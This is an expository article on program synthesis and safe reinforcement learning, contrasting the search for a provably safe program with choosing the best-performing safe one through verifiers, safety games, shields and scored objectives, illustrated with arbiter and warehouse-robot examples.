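# Finding a provably safe program and choosing the best-performing safe program: two different objectives

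## What does it mean to admit a safe program, and what does it mean to rank safe programs?

Program synthesis builds programs automatically from a statement of what they must do. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to control something, such as a robot or a game character. Both fields search a large space of possible programs, and users often want a program that never breaks a stated rule and also does its job well. Proving that one program never breaks the rule does not show whether another safe program would do the job better. Comparing safe programs requires a score and a decision about which inputs the score should count.

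### Three controllers that pass the same check

*Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an arbiter, a controller that decides when a client may use a shared resource. At each step, the client may request access and the arbiter may grant it. Every request must get a grant in the same step or the next one. Three arbiters obey this rule whatever the client does. The constant arbiter grants access at every step, even without a request. The prompt arbiter grants access exactly when the client requests it. The delaying arbiter waits a step whenever the rule allows, so that one grant can cover two requests in a row.

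The same arbiters, under the same rule, can rank differently depending on how they are scored. Suppose we want few grants, so a step earns 1 point if the arbiter makes no grant and 0 if it does. Bloem and colleagues score each arbiter by its long-run average on the worst possible sequence of requests, which here is a request at every step. The delaying arbiter gets 1/2, and the constant and prompt arbiters get 0. If a step instead earns 0 only when the arbiter makes an unnecessary grant, the worst case is a client that never sends a request, and the prompt and delaying arbiters both get 1 while the constant arbiter gets 0. Another score in the paper favors fast replies. It gives 1 to a run in which every request is granted at once and 1/2 to a run in which every grant comes a step late, so the prompt arbiter ranks above the delaying one.

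The ranking also depends on the choice of inputs. Suppose a request arrives at random in one step out of ten, and we score each arbiter on its average instead of its worst case, deducting a point for every grant. The constant arbiter still gets 0. The prompt arbiter gets 0.9, and the delaying arbiter, which makes one grant every eleven steps on average, gets about 0.91. So the prompt arbiter, which tied for last in the worst case, is almost as good as the best on average.

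A *candidate* is any program or policy that a search proposes. A *safety specification* is a yes-or-no condition that every permitted behaviour of the program must meet. *Admission* is the decision that a candidate meets this specification, and the candidates that pass form the *admitted set*. *Ranking* means ordering the admitted candidates by a performance score.

### How the searches work

In the lecture notes *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, Solar-Lezama (2018) distinguishes synthesis from ordinary compilation by its use of search. A compiler applies transformation rules on a fixed schedule, while a synthesizer searches for a program that satisfies the stated requirements. Those requirements often consist of a precondition, which describes the valid inputs, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy for every valid input.

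Writing a good postcondition is harder than it sounds. Solar-Lezama gives the example of sorting [3, 2, 4, 2, 1]. If the condition only requires the output to be in order, [5, 5, 5, 5, 5] passes. If every output element must also occur in the input, [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] still passes. If every input element must also occur in the output, [1, 2, 3, 4, 4] still passes. A program that produced any of these outputs would belong to the admitted set for the condition it passed, because admission is always relative to the specification as written.

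A common way to run the search is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). The synthesizer first proposes a program that works on one initial input. A *verifier*, a procedure that tries to prove that the program meets the specification, then looks for a *counterexample*, an input on which the program fails. Each counterexample goes onto a list, and the next proposed program must work on every input in the list. This rules out the failed program and every other program that fails on the same input. The loop ends when the verifier can find no more counterexamples.

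CEGIS works best when a wrong program fails on many inputs, and has a known weakness when the program fails only on one rare pair. Solar-Lezama gives the example of finding a constant c such that x never equals y + c, for any x and y. No such constant exists, but some constant works for any finite list of pairs, so each counterexample leads to another wrong proposal.

No step in this loop measures performance. The safe program it returns depends on the order in which the search tries candidates. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) notes that CEGIS tries candidates of increasing size and so tends to return the simplest one. Such a search might therefore return a program like the constant arbiter, which can ignore its input. In newer versions, a language model writes the proposals. *AxDafny* (2026) pairs Gemini 3.1 Pro with the verifier for Dafny, a programming language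 with built-in support for proofs. It obtained verified results on 725 of 782 tasks in a benchmark where the model supplies missing proof hints. That figure measures how often verification succeeds, not how fast or useful the verified programs are.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard model of reinforcement learning. A *policy* chooses an action based on the environment's current state, and the environment then moves to a new state and gives a numerical reward. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, sometimes with later rewards given less weight. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. Plain reinforcement learning therefore scores policies but has no rule they must satisfy, the reverse of plain synthesis.

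### The two problems, stated formally

Write $P$ for the space of candidates and $D$ for a set of inputs. Let $\Phi(x, y)$ be the safety specification, true or false for an input $x$ and an output $y$. The admitted set for $D$ is

$$A_D = \{\, p \in P : \Phi(x, p(x)) \text{ holds for every } x \in D \,\}.$$

$D$ is the *certified domain*: the inputs, problem sizes, start states and time horizon that the proof covers. The *target domain* $T$ consists of the inputs on which people will use the program, weighted by how often each comes up. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward for producing $y$ on $x$, performance on $T$ is the average

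$$J_T(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\,[\, r(x, p(x)) \,].$$

The two objectives are then:

- Admission: find any $p$ in $A_D$.
- Ranking, carried through to a choice: find the $p$ in $A_D$ with the highest $J_T(p)$.

Bornholt, Torlak and colleagues (2016), in *Optimizing Synthesis with Metasketches*, define nearly the same pair of problems for ordinary code, with a cost to minimise instead of a score to maximise. They point out that if every program has the same cost, the optimal version of the problem reduces to the plain one. Their example is a program that returns the larger of two numbers. If each operation costs 1 unit, a correct version that compares the numbers and branches on the result costs 2. Another correct version, which costs 4, takes the difference between the numbers, multiplies it by 1 or 0 depending on which number is larger, and adds the product to the first number. On hardware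 where a branch costs 8 units, the branching version costs 9, so the arithmetic version is best. The gap between admitted programs can be much wider than this. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, found that many programs that meet a specification get very low reward.

$D$ determines which programs are admitted, and $T$ determines how they are ranked. Adding inputs to $D$ can shrink the admitted set but never enlarge it, because a program must also be safe on the new inputs. Changing $T$ leaves the same programs admitted but can completely change their order. An input that occurs once in a million uses counts fully for admission but hardly at all for $J_T$.

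The same formulas cover policies if $x$ is a start state, $p(x)$ is the entire run from that state, and $r$ is the return. If the environment is random, $x$ can include the random seed. It is important to judge the whole run because a state can satisfy the constraints now and still lead to a violation. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) separates states that satisfy the constraints now from states from which the policy will keep satisfying them. A car travelling fast towards a wall ten metres away is in the first group but not the second, because it has not crashed yet but will. For the same reason, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish step-wise verification, which checks whether the policy can choose an unsafe action in a given state, from multi-step verification,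 which checks whether any run can reach an unsafe state. Errors too small to matter at any one step can add up over a long run.

Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker condition than "for every $x$". In the formulation that *CSPO* (2026) adopts, a policy is safe if its expected cost does not exceed a limit, and the goal is to find the safe policy with the highest return. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01, then, ignoring discounting, a policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred counts as safe, though it would not be in $A_D$ for a rule against crashing.

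A best program may also not exist. Bloem and colleagues describe an arbiter that must eventually grant every request and should make as few grants as possible. An arbiter that makes a grant every $k$ steps scores $1 - 1/k$, so a larger $k$ always scores higher, and no arbiter with finite memory reaches the limit of 1. In such cases, the realistic aim is a program that scores within some small distance of the limit.

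### Nothing bad happens, and something good does

In computer science, "safety" has a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) builds on a distinction that Leslie Lamport drew in 1977. A *safety property* requires that some "bad thing", such as two processes using the same resource at once, never happens. A *liveness property* requires that some "good thing", such as a program finishing, eventually happens.

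Formally, a run that violates a safety property has an identifiable point after which no continuation can repair it. Liveness violations have no such point, because whatever has happened so far, the required event could still occur. An observer can therefore detect a safety violation when it happens, but can never establish a liveness violation by watching for a finite time. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of a program's runs is the combination of one safety property and one liveness property.

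Adding a deadline turns a liveness property, such as "every request gets a grant eventually", into a safety property, such as "every request gets a grant within two steps". The second is a safety property because two steps without a grant after a request are enough to prove a violation.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, must visit the break room at least once, and must never enter the conference room while it is occupied. Only the conference-room clause is a safety property. A robot that never leaves the storage room where it started satisfies that clause but makes none of the required visits.

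One response is to add further yes-or-no requirements until idle or silly programs fail. Bloem and colleagues argue against relying on this, because such requirements are easy to forget, hard to get right, and often produce a specification that no program can meet. They prefer to keep the rule short and use a score to express "as few unnecessary grants as possible". That seems right for matters of degree, but it is less convincing for something like a medical alarm, where a late response is itself the harm and a hard deadline belongs in $\Phi$.

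### Safe programs and provably safe programs

A program can belong to $A_D$ even if no one can prove that it does. A verifier is *sound* if every program it passes is safe, and *complete* if it passes every safe program. Solar-Lezama describes a standard method of generating proof conditions that is sound but incomplete, so a program may still be correct when the method fails to prove it. The programs that a sound verifier $V$ can prove safe form a subset $A_D^V$ of $A_D$, usually a smaller set.

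A simple example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a program computes $x - x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and its output must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The output is always 0, so the program is safe. A verifier that tracks only ranges of values subtracts the range [0, 1] from itself, gets [−1, 1], and cannot prove the program safe. If it splits the inputs into [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1], it gets [−0.5, 0.5] for each half and can prove the program safe.

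Verifiers for neural networks face this problem on a large scale. They compute outer bounds on what the network can do, and Marzari and colleagues say these bounds are sometimes too coarse to certify or refute a property. Splitting the inputs tightens the bounds, but in the worst case the number of verification calls grows exponentially. To verify whole runs, most methods also assume that the environment's dynamics are known or well approximated, so the proof depends on the model of the environment as much as on the policy.

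Time limits further shrink the set of programs that can be proved safe. *SkillForge* (2026), a system that generates verified Dafny programs, allows five rounds of repair and 30 seconds per verification call. A correct program whose proof takes a minute fails under that limit but might pass under a longer one.

A rejected candidate may therefore still be safe. König, Marton and colleagues (2026) state in *VESPA* that their verifier's "safe" verdict is always a proof, while its "unsafe" verdict may be inaccurate. As a result, the best program in $A_D^V$ can be worse than the best program in $A_D$. The size of this loss is hard to know because nobody has a list of the safe programs that the verifier failed to prove safe. A search can reduce the loss by favouring programs that are easy to verify. Solar-Lezama sees this option as a reason why synthesis can be easier than verifying somebody else's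 code. However, it may also steer the search away from programs that perform well but are hard to prove safe.

*Falsification* is a form of testing that searches for a counterexample. Manganaris and colleagues explain that it is good at finding bugs but gives a weaker guarantee than verification. The search may find no counterexample only because it checked the wrong cases.

### How the target domain outgrows the others

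A candidate is built using one set of inputs, its proof covers another, and it will run on a third. *Out-of-domain* inputs are those outside the set used to build or train the candidate, and the target domain often contains many of them.

A program may have to handle larger problems than it was built for. For example, a policy that learned to stack a few blocks may have to stack many, and an arbiter designed for two clients may have to serve twenty. A program may also have to run for longer, as when a controller that stays safe for 10 steps has to run for 200. A proof may cover only some of the positions in which the system can start. König and colleagues cite earlier proofs for a standard car-control task that covered 15–30% of the possible start positions. Finally, the environment can change, as when a robot leaves the simulator or a car drives in a new city.

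Kirk and colleagues formalise this last kind of change with a *context*, a parameter such as a level number or a weather condition that stays fixed during an episode and determines the environment. Performance on the target domain is then the expected return over the test contexts. In Procgen, a suite of games with automatically generated levels, researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels and evaluate it on the full range. Those 200 levels are a random sample from the full range, so training and test levels come from the same source. Simulation and the real world have no such link, so forecasting how a robot will perform when it moves from one to the other requires a further assumption about what they have in common.

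## Why does a proof of safety not pick out the best program?

A safety check gives the same result for every program it admits, so it cannot rank them. Suppose two programs $p$ and $q$ in the admitted set $A_D$ have different outputs on some input $x$ that comes up in use. If $p(x)$ earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, $p$ performs better, but if $q(x)$ earns the 1 instead, $q$ does. Neither the safety specification $\Phi$ nor the two proofs of safety change between these cases, so the proofs cannot determine which program performs better.

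### A robot and a row of shelves

Suppose a warehouse robot has to fetch an item from a row of shelves with numbers from 1 to $n$. Each shelf holds one item, the items stand in order of their product codes, and the item the robot wants is always there somewhere. The robot must never open a shelf outside 1 to $n$. Here are five programs for it:

- *Idle* opens nothing.
- *Scan* opens shelf 1, then shelf 2, and so on until it finds the item.
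- *Split* spends six steps on set-up and then does a binary search. It opens the middle shelf, uses the code there to rule out half of the row, and repeats this on the other half.
- *Eight* works like Scan but gives up after shelf 8, or after shelf $n$ if the row is shorter.
- *Pairs* opens two neighbouring shelves in each step: 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, until it finds the item.

| Program | Worst case at $n = 8$ | Worst case at $n = 1{,}024$ | Safe for |
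|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | never finds the item | never finds the item | every $n$ |
| Scan | 8 steps | 1,024 steps | every $n$ |
| Split | 10 steps | 17 steps | every $n$ |
| Eight | 8 steps | misses items on 1,016 shelves | every $n$ |
| Pairs | 4 steps | 512 steps | even $n$ only |

Idle is safe but useless, and it would rank first if the score counted only steps. The score therefore has to penalize a missed item more than any number of steps.

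At $n = 8$, Scan and Eight do the same thing for every item, so no test at that size can distinguish them. They first differ at $n = 9$, where Eight starts to miss items. Scan performs better than Split at $n = 8$, but the two perform equally well at $n = 10$, and Split performs better at every larger size.

Pairs would pass a check at $n = 8$ alone and then rank first. But at $n = 9$, if the item is on the last shelf, Pairs opens shelves 9 and 10, which breaks the rule. A second check at $n = 1{,}024$ would not reveal the fault, because 1,024 is even.

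Requiring a proof of safety for every $n$, the widest possible certified domain, would rule out Pairs but would not rank the other four programs. They are all safe at every size, so Idle would still tie with Split.

### What the proof contains

Scan keeps a counter $i$, which starts at 1. As long as $i \le n$ and the item is still missing, it opens shelf $i$ and adds 1 to $i$. The proof that Scan is safe uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after each pass. Here the invariant is that $i$ is at least 1 and the robot has opened only shelves between 1 and $n$. At the start, $i$ is 1 and the robot has opened nothing. A pass begins only if $i \le n$, so the shelf it opens is in range, and adding 1 keeps $i$ at least 1. The proof therefore holds for every $n$. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes invariance arguments like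 this one as the way to prove safety properties in general. The same argument fails for Pairs, because $i \le n$ guarantees that shelf $i$ is in range but not that shelf $i + 1$ is.

The proof does not involve where the item is or how many steps the search takes. It would still work if Scan opened every shelf twice, or carried on to the end of the row after finding the item. Some proofs do contain information about performance. A proof that Split needs at most 17 steps at $n = 1{,}024$ has to show that each opening rules out about half of the remaining shelves, but a proof of safety can leave that out.

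*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes a test for how much of a program the specification determines. The specification *covers* a value in the program if changing that value would violate the specification. The shelf rule covers none of the robot's choices between in-range shelves, since swapping one for another never breaks the rule. The synthesis tool fills in whatever the specification leaves open, so different tools return different programs for the same specification.

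A synthesizer can return a correct program that is much slower than necessary. *Resource-Guided Program Synthesis* (Knoth, Polikarpova and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from Synquid, a synthesizer that tries candidates in order of size and returns the first correct one. For removing adjacent duplicates from a list, Synquid returned a program that was slightly shorter than the efficient version but took exponential time. For finding the common elements of two sorted lists of lengths $m$ and $n$, it returned a program that takes roughly $m \cdot n$ steps, although $m + n$ are enough.

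Such cases were a minority when Hu, Cyphert and colleagues (2021) tested Synquid on 77 problems in *Synthesis with Asymptotic Resource Bounds*. It solved 75, and a more efficient program existed for 10 of those. The smallest correct program is often also fast. But Knoth and colleagues note that most of their standard problems supplied only the building blocks that a solution needs, which left little room for a slow solution. Synquid produced the slow program for finding common elements only when its library included a function that searches a whole list. A search that ignores efficiency should therefore produce slow programs more often as its library grows.

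### Every input, or the average input

A single rare input can make a program unsafe while barely changing its average running time. Suppose a faulty version of Scan opens one shelf too many whenever it finds the item on the last shelf. This fault makes the program unsafe, but at $n = 1{,}024$, with every item equally likely, it raises the average only from 512.5 steps to about 512.501. Replacing the original Scan with Split, by contrast, lowers the average to about 15 steps without changing the safety verdict.

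Judging performance by the worst case would make it more like safety, but it can miss real differences, as it did with the arbiters. *Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2011) gives a similar case with two clients. A controller that alternates between them has the same worst case as one that makes a client wait only when both send requests at once, but when requests are rare, the alternating controller delays about half of them.

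The average also depends on how often each input occurs. When every item is equally likely, Split averages far fewer steps than Scan at $n = 1{,}024$. But if 98% of orders are for the item on shelf 1 and the rest are spread evenly over the other shelves, Scan averages about 11 steps and Split about 16. Both proofs of safety hold for any pattern of orders, so neither helps decide which pattern to expect.

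### Programs that do nothing

Many programs, like Idle, satisfy a safety property by doing nothing. Lamport notes in *Session 9 Liveness* that an algorithm trivially satisfies mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes never use a resource at once, if no process ever uses the resource. But doing nothing is safe only where the bad event needs some action by the program. An arbiter that must grant each request within two steps breaks a safety property by doing nothing, and so does a car that keeps rolling towards a wall. The newsletter Computer Things therefore overstates the point when it says that a system satisfies all safety properties if it just sits there.

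A specification can also be so weak that almost any program satisfies it. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs using another team's published method. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the attempts. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked basic properties such as termination, but not whether the program did the task. Most of these programs still passed their tests. On a harder benchmark, LiveCodeBench v6, the verifier accepted 92.2% of attempts, but only 55.2% passed their tests.

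A postcondition helps only if it is strong enough, as the sorting example showed. Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that ties every proof to a separately written specification. On two sets of Rust programming tasks, 11.48% and 14.82% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are one likely cause, though errors in the tests or in translating the programs could also explain some failures.

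The same thing happens in reinforcement learning, where researchers usually measure safety instead of proving it. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) compared training methods on Hopper Velocity, in which a simulated one-legged robot must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. Policies trained with SB-TRPO, CPO and C-TRPO kept to the limit in practically every episode. Their average returns, counting any episode with a violation as 0, were 860, 880 and 4.2, respectively. The difference between SB-TRPO and CPO is well within the variation between training runs, but the C-TRPO policy was barely doing the task.

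Wagner and colleagues show how training can lead to such a policy. In their example, an agent earns its reward by entering a second state, where one action is harmful and another is harmless. The best policy always enters and then takes the harmless action. But while the agent still sometimes takes the harmful action, the quickest way to reduce harm is to enter less often. When CPO has no safe policy within reach, it always reduces harm the quickest way, so the agent never becomes more likely to enter than it was at the start. If the agent starts with a 50% chance of entering, it ends up with at most half of the possible return. This cannot fully explain the results on Hopper Velocity, where CPO did well. On a similar task with a swimming robot, CPO was safe in 99% of episodes with a return of −3.8, while SB-TRPO was safe in 98% with a return of 48.

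### Would a fuller specification remove the problem?

One could object that all these specifications were too weak. If the shelf rule also required the robot to find the item, Idle and Eight would fail. If it required the robot to find it within $7 + \log_2 n$ steps, rounded down, Split would be the only one of the five programs to pass at every size.

This reply is correct for hard limits, since a deadline is itself a safety property. Synthesizers can also use such limits. Knoth and colleagues' ReSyn takes a limit on steps as part of the specification, and it found the $m + n$ program for common elements. Hu and colleagues' SynPlexity takes a limit on how fast the number of steps may grow with input size. When the specification requires only that a program multiply $x$ by $y$ correctly, Synquid produces one that adds $y$ to itself $x$ times. Given a limit proportional to $\log x$, SynPlexity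 finds a program that halves $x$ at each stage.

But a specification with a limit is still a yes-or-no test. A version of Split with five set-up steps instead of six would get the same result as the original. One could find the best program by lowering the limit until no program meets it, then choosing any program that met the last achievable limit. This works, but only because it uses the limit as a score to rank programs. It also requires a proof that no program can meet the next lower limit. Bloem and colleagues show that an algorithm can always settle this question for finite-state controllers under a safety rule. No algorithm can settle it in every case for recursive programs.

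Somebody also has to choose the limit, often before the program exists. Hu and colleagues criticize ReSyn for requiring users to supply exact coefficients. SynPlexity avoids this by ignoring constant factors, but they can matter. A limit proportional to $\log n$ would admit a version of Split with 6,000 set-up steps and reject Scan, which beats Split at $n = 8$. Bloem and colleagues object to fixed limits because the right number of steps depends on how many clients the system serves. A limit of 10 steps suits Split at $n = 8$, but at $n = 1{,}024$ no program that opens one shelf at a time can meet it.

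Limits also make the search slower. ReSyn's median time was about 2.5 times Synquid's. For common elements, ReSyn took 30.8 seconds and Synquid took 1.1. For the difference between two lists, they took 173.5 and 1.3 seconds. Generating correct programs until one met the limit was slower still, and had not succeeded on either task after ten minutes. SynPlexity also rejects some programs that do meet the limit, because its analysis always counts the branch that uses the most resources, even if no input can lead there.

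Averages are harder to write into a specification than limits. Wayne notes in *Hypermodeling Hyperproperties* that a maximum response time under 10 milliseconds is a safety property, but an average under 10 milliseconds is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. For example, suppose shelf 1 holds apples, shelf 2 holds pears, and orders for each are equally common. A robot that always starts at shelf 1 averages 1.5 steps, and so does a robot that always starts at shelf 2. A third robot that starts at shelf 2 for apples and at shelf 1 for pears averages 2. Each of its runs is identical to a run of one of the first two robots, so no rule that checks one run at a time, as $\Phi$ does, can accept those two and reject the third.

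Clarkson and Schneider get around this by judging the whole set of a system's runs together. They call a condition on that set a *hyperproperty*, such as "the mean response time over all runs is at most one second." Average performance can therefore be a yes-or-no requirement, but they had no complete method for verifying such requirements in general. The requirement must also state how often each input occurs. A warehouse that required an average of at most 20 steps would have to recheck its programs whenever customers changed what they ordered, while the rule about shelves 1 to $n$ would need no new proof.

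## Can everything safe be computed first and the best chosen inside it?

Proving that one program is safe doesn't show which safe program performs best. A more ambitious approach is to compute everything that safe programs could do, then search for the best program in that set. An algorithm can do this exactly, whatever score is used to measure performance, if the model is finite and the rule is that certain states must never occur. The approach can miss good programs if the rule also requires something to happen eventually, and it fails in some models if the rule permits a small probability of harm.

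### Removing the states that are already lost

A *safety game* has two players, a controller and an environment. On each turn, the controller picks an action and the environment picks one of that action's possible results. The controller wins if the game never enters a bad state. The environment stands for everything the controller can't control, and the analysis assumes that it always picks the result that is worst for the controller.

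Suppose a warehouse robot must never collide with a forklift. The robot picks an action, and if the table lists two results, the forklift's driver decides which one happens.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | wait | Dock |
| Dock | leave | Aisle |
| Aisle | return | Dock |
| Aisle | deliver | Dock or Aisle |
| Aisle | shortcut | Dock or Crossing |
| Crossing | stop | Aisle or Corner |
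| Crossing | hurry | Dock or Corner |
| Corner | forward | Dock or Collision |
| Corner | back | Aisle or Collision |

Collision is the fifth state and the only bad one. The algorithm works backwards from it, marking a state as lost if every action there has a possible result that is already lost. The first pass marks Corner, because both actions there can end in Collision. The second pass marks Crossing, because both actions there can lead to Corner. The third pass marks nothing, so the algorithm stops. The shortcut from Aisle could lead to Crossing, but the robot can return or deliver instead, and neither action at Dock leads to a lost state.

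If $B$ is the set of bad states, the passes compute

$$L_0 = B, \qquad L_{i+1} = L_i \cup \{\, s : \text{every action at } s \text{ has a possible result in } L_i \,\}.$$

*Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) calls the final set the *attractor* of the bad states. The states outside it, here Dock and Aisle, form the *winning region*.

A robot at Crossing has not broken the rule, but a hostile driver could force a collision within two turns. A considerate driver would let the robot get away. *Games on Graphs* (2024) gives each state in an attractor a rank, which is the number of the pass that added it. Here, the rank is also the most turns a hostile driver would need to force a collision. The same work proves that one of the two players can force a win from any state, so the algorithm leaves no state undecided.

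According to *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022), the computation's running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible moves. But it solves one finite game at a time, so a larger warehouse needs a new computation unless a separate proof covers every size.

### One set of permissions for every safe strategy

We then allow an action in the winning region exactly when all its possible results stay in the region. At Dock, the robot may wait or leave, and at Aisle, it may return or deliver. It may not take the shortcut. In this literature, a *strategy* can allow several actions in the same state. This one is the *maximally permissive strategy*, which allows every action that some safe strategy could take.

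Any controller that keeps to these permissions is safe, because it never leaves the region and the region contains no bad state. It also always has an allowed action, because the algorithm would have marked as lost any state where every action could lead to a lost state. Conversely, every safe controller keeps to the permissions, because if it took a blocked action in the region, the environment could move the game to a lost state and force a violation from there. There is only one maximally permissive strategy, since any two would each have to allow everything the other allows, which makes them identical.

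Optimising afterwards therefore loses no safe behaviour. The robot has infinitely many safe strategies, such as making 50 deliveries and then waiting forever, and four permissions describe them all. If each delivery earns 3 points, the robot can guarantee an average of at most 1.5 points per step, by alternating between leaving the dock and delivering. If leaving the dock also loses the robot 4 points for battery wear, waiting becomes the best strategy, but the permissions stay the same. A shortcut worth 5 points would earn more with a considerate driver, but the rule itself excludes it.

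The permissions depend only on the current state, so that state must record everything the rule concerns. A speed limit concerns two successive positions, and an acceleration limit concerns three. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proves that enforcing an acceleration limit can require remembering the last two positions. With 100 possible positions, there are 10,000 such pairs. The paper's method reduces the work by solving for the speed limit first and discarding the pairs it rules out before solving for the acceleration limit.

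A *shield* applies such permissions while a policy runs. It can give the policy a list of allowed actions or replace a blocked action with an allowed one. Cano Córdoba (2025) proves in *Towards Responsible AI* that a shield built from the maximally permissive strategy interferes as little as any correct shield can. This guarantee covers which actions the shield blocks. When several replacements are safe, the shield also needs a way to rank them. One score in the thesis favours states many moves away from any unsafe state, and another favours states that would stay safe even if the controller's information arrived late.

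A shield that receives each state one step late can allow an action only if that action is safe in every state the system may have reached by then. In one of the thesis's examples, a shield can always find a safe action if it remembers the controller's last action, but not otherwise.

### Learning the reward inside the permissions

*Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) uses this separation when the designer does not know the reward in advance, for example because it depends on a human operator's preferences. The method computes a permissive strategy and deletes every move that strategy does not allow from the game. A learning algorithm then explores the remaining moves, none of which can break the rule, so it stays safe even during training. The algorithm, maximin-Q learning, estimates how much reward each action can guarantee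 against the worst replies, and updates these estimates as it plays.

In the first test, two robots take turns on a square grid. The controlled robot must never share a cell with the other one, and it earns 1 point whenever its move leaves it diagonal to the other. A point earned $k$ moves later counts as $0.9^k$. If the robot needs $k$ extra moves to reach a diagonal position, it can therefore earn at most $0.9^k / (1 - 0.9)$, which is 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29 for $k$ from 0 to 3. On a 4-by-4 grid, the learned values converged to exactly these numbers, so the learned strategy was optimal. On a 10-by-10 grid, the game had 19,440 states. Computing the permissions took 300 seconds on a laptop, and learning took another 772 seconds.

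This guarantee of optimality requires a maximally permissive strategy, which some rules lack. Cano Córdoba gives an example with two actions, $a$ and $b$, and the rule that the controller must take $a$ at least once. The controller can wait ten steps or a thousand before taking $a$. But a shield that always allows one more $b$ also allows $b$ forever, which breaks the rule. A correct shield must therefore force $a$ at some point, which interferes with a controller that would have taken $a$ one step later.

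Wen and colleagues measured how much reward this loses on a 3-by-3 grid, where the robot also had to keep returning to either of two corner cells, with no deadline. With the permissive strategy they computed for this requirement, the best learned reward was 5.74. They then limited how many moves the robot could make without visiting either corner, which turned the requirement into a safety rule.

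| Counter limit | Best learned reward | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.74 | 9.9 s |
| 4 | 8.09 | 9.7 s |
| 8 | 9.24 | 27 s |
| 14 | 9.70 | 84 s |
| 20 | 9.86 | 276 s |

Adding a deadline makes the rule stricter, but even the tightest deadline gave a better result than the open-ended rule in about the same time. Each version with a deadline has its own maximally permissive strategy, whereas the strategy for the open-ended rule left out many good ways of obeying it. A looser deadline allows more behaviour and therefore a higher reward, but learning takes longer.

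### Solving for the best controller directly

If the designer knows the score in advance, no learning is needed. Bloem and colleagues turn the rule and the score into one *mean-payoff game*, in which the controller tries to maximise its long-run average reward against the worst-case environment. In the game for their one-client arbiter, the only forbidden move is to withhold a grant when a request from the previous step is still open. The constant, prompt and delaying arbiters all avoid that move and differ only where the rule allows a choice.

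To combine the rule with the score, Bloem and colleagues give a run that breaks the rule a value of 0, and every other run a value of 1 plus its score. If the score penalises only unnecessary grants, the best arbiter gets a value of 2, with 1 for obeying the rule and 1 for never making an unnecessary grant.

A designer may rank several scores by priority. Suppose an arbiter serves two clients, must answer each within three steps, and can make only one grant at a time. Both clients send a request every second step. If the arbiter always serves Client 1 first, the scores for fast replies are 1 for Client 1 and 1/2 for Client 2. If it always serves Client 2 first, the scores swap. The two scores add up to 1.5 either way. A *lexicographic* order compares Client 1's scores and uses Client 2's only to break ties, so it ranks serving Client 1 first above serving Client 2 first.

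The solution method combines the two rewards into one by multiplying the first by a number $m$ and adding the second, with $m$ large enough that no gain in the second can make up for a loss in the first. Bloem and colleagues prove that the players can do as well as possible without remembering the past, so best play ends in a cycle no longer than the number of states, $|S|$. Because rewards are whole numbers, if two cycles have different averages for the first reward, those averages differ by at least $1/|S|^2$. If the second reward is never more than $R$, then $m = |S|^2 R + 1$ is enough. With 10 states and $R = 1$, $m$ is 101. The smallest possible difference in the first average, 1/100, then counts for 1.01, which is more than the second reward can contribute.

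For a safety rule and scores of this kind, a best controller with finite memory always exists. Finding it can take much longer than finding the winning region. Even for a single score, Bloem and colleagues' upper bound on the running time grows with the tenth power of the number of moves in the specification, though many games may take far less time.

### Rules that depend on an assumption

Many specifications require the controller to keep a guarantee G if the environment keeps an assumption A. "If A then G" is true whenever A is false, so a controller can satisfy the specification by making A false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that no player gets injured, and then injures a player.

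The formal example is another arbiter. The specification assumes that the client sends infinitely many requests but never repeats a request before it gets a grant, and it requires the arbiter to grant every request in the next step. If the arbiter never grants anything, then after the first request the client must either repeat it without a grant or stop sending requests, and both break the assumption. This arbiter therefore meets the specification, and a set of everything the specification allows would include it.

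One fix is to require the controller to keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. This rules out the arbiter that never grants, because it breaks its guarantee before the client breaks an assumption. But if the guarantee only requires a grant eventually, the arbiter doesn't break it at any particular moment and can still refuse forever.

Another repair is to score each run. Ordinary synthesis gives a run 0 if the assumption holds and the guarantee fails, and 1 otherwise. Giving 2 to every run that keeps the guarantee doesn't change the admitted set, but it ranks an arbiter that grants every request in the next step above one that never grants. The score also helps when the environment breaks the assumption on its own. A flight control system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals could meet its specification by ignoring every plane once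 the 101st arrives, but it would score higher if it kept meeting its guarantees.

### When the rule permits a small risk

A rule against any risk can leave a controller with very few allowed actions. On a slippery floor, for example, almost every move near a pit carries some chance of falling in. Users may instead accept a small probability of harm across the whole run. The usual model is then a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which each action leads to the possible next states with known probabilities.

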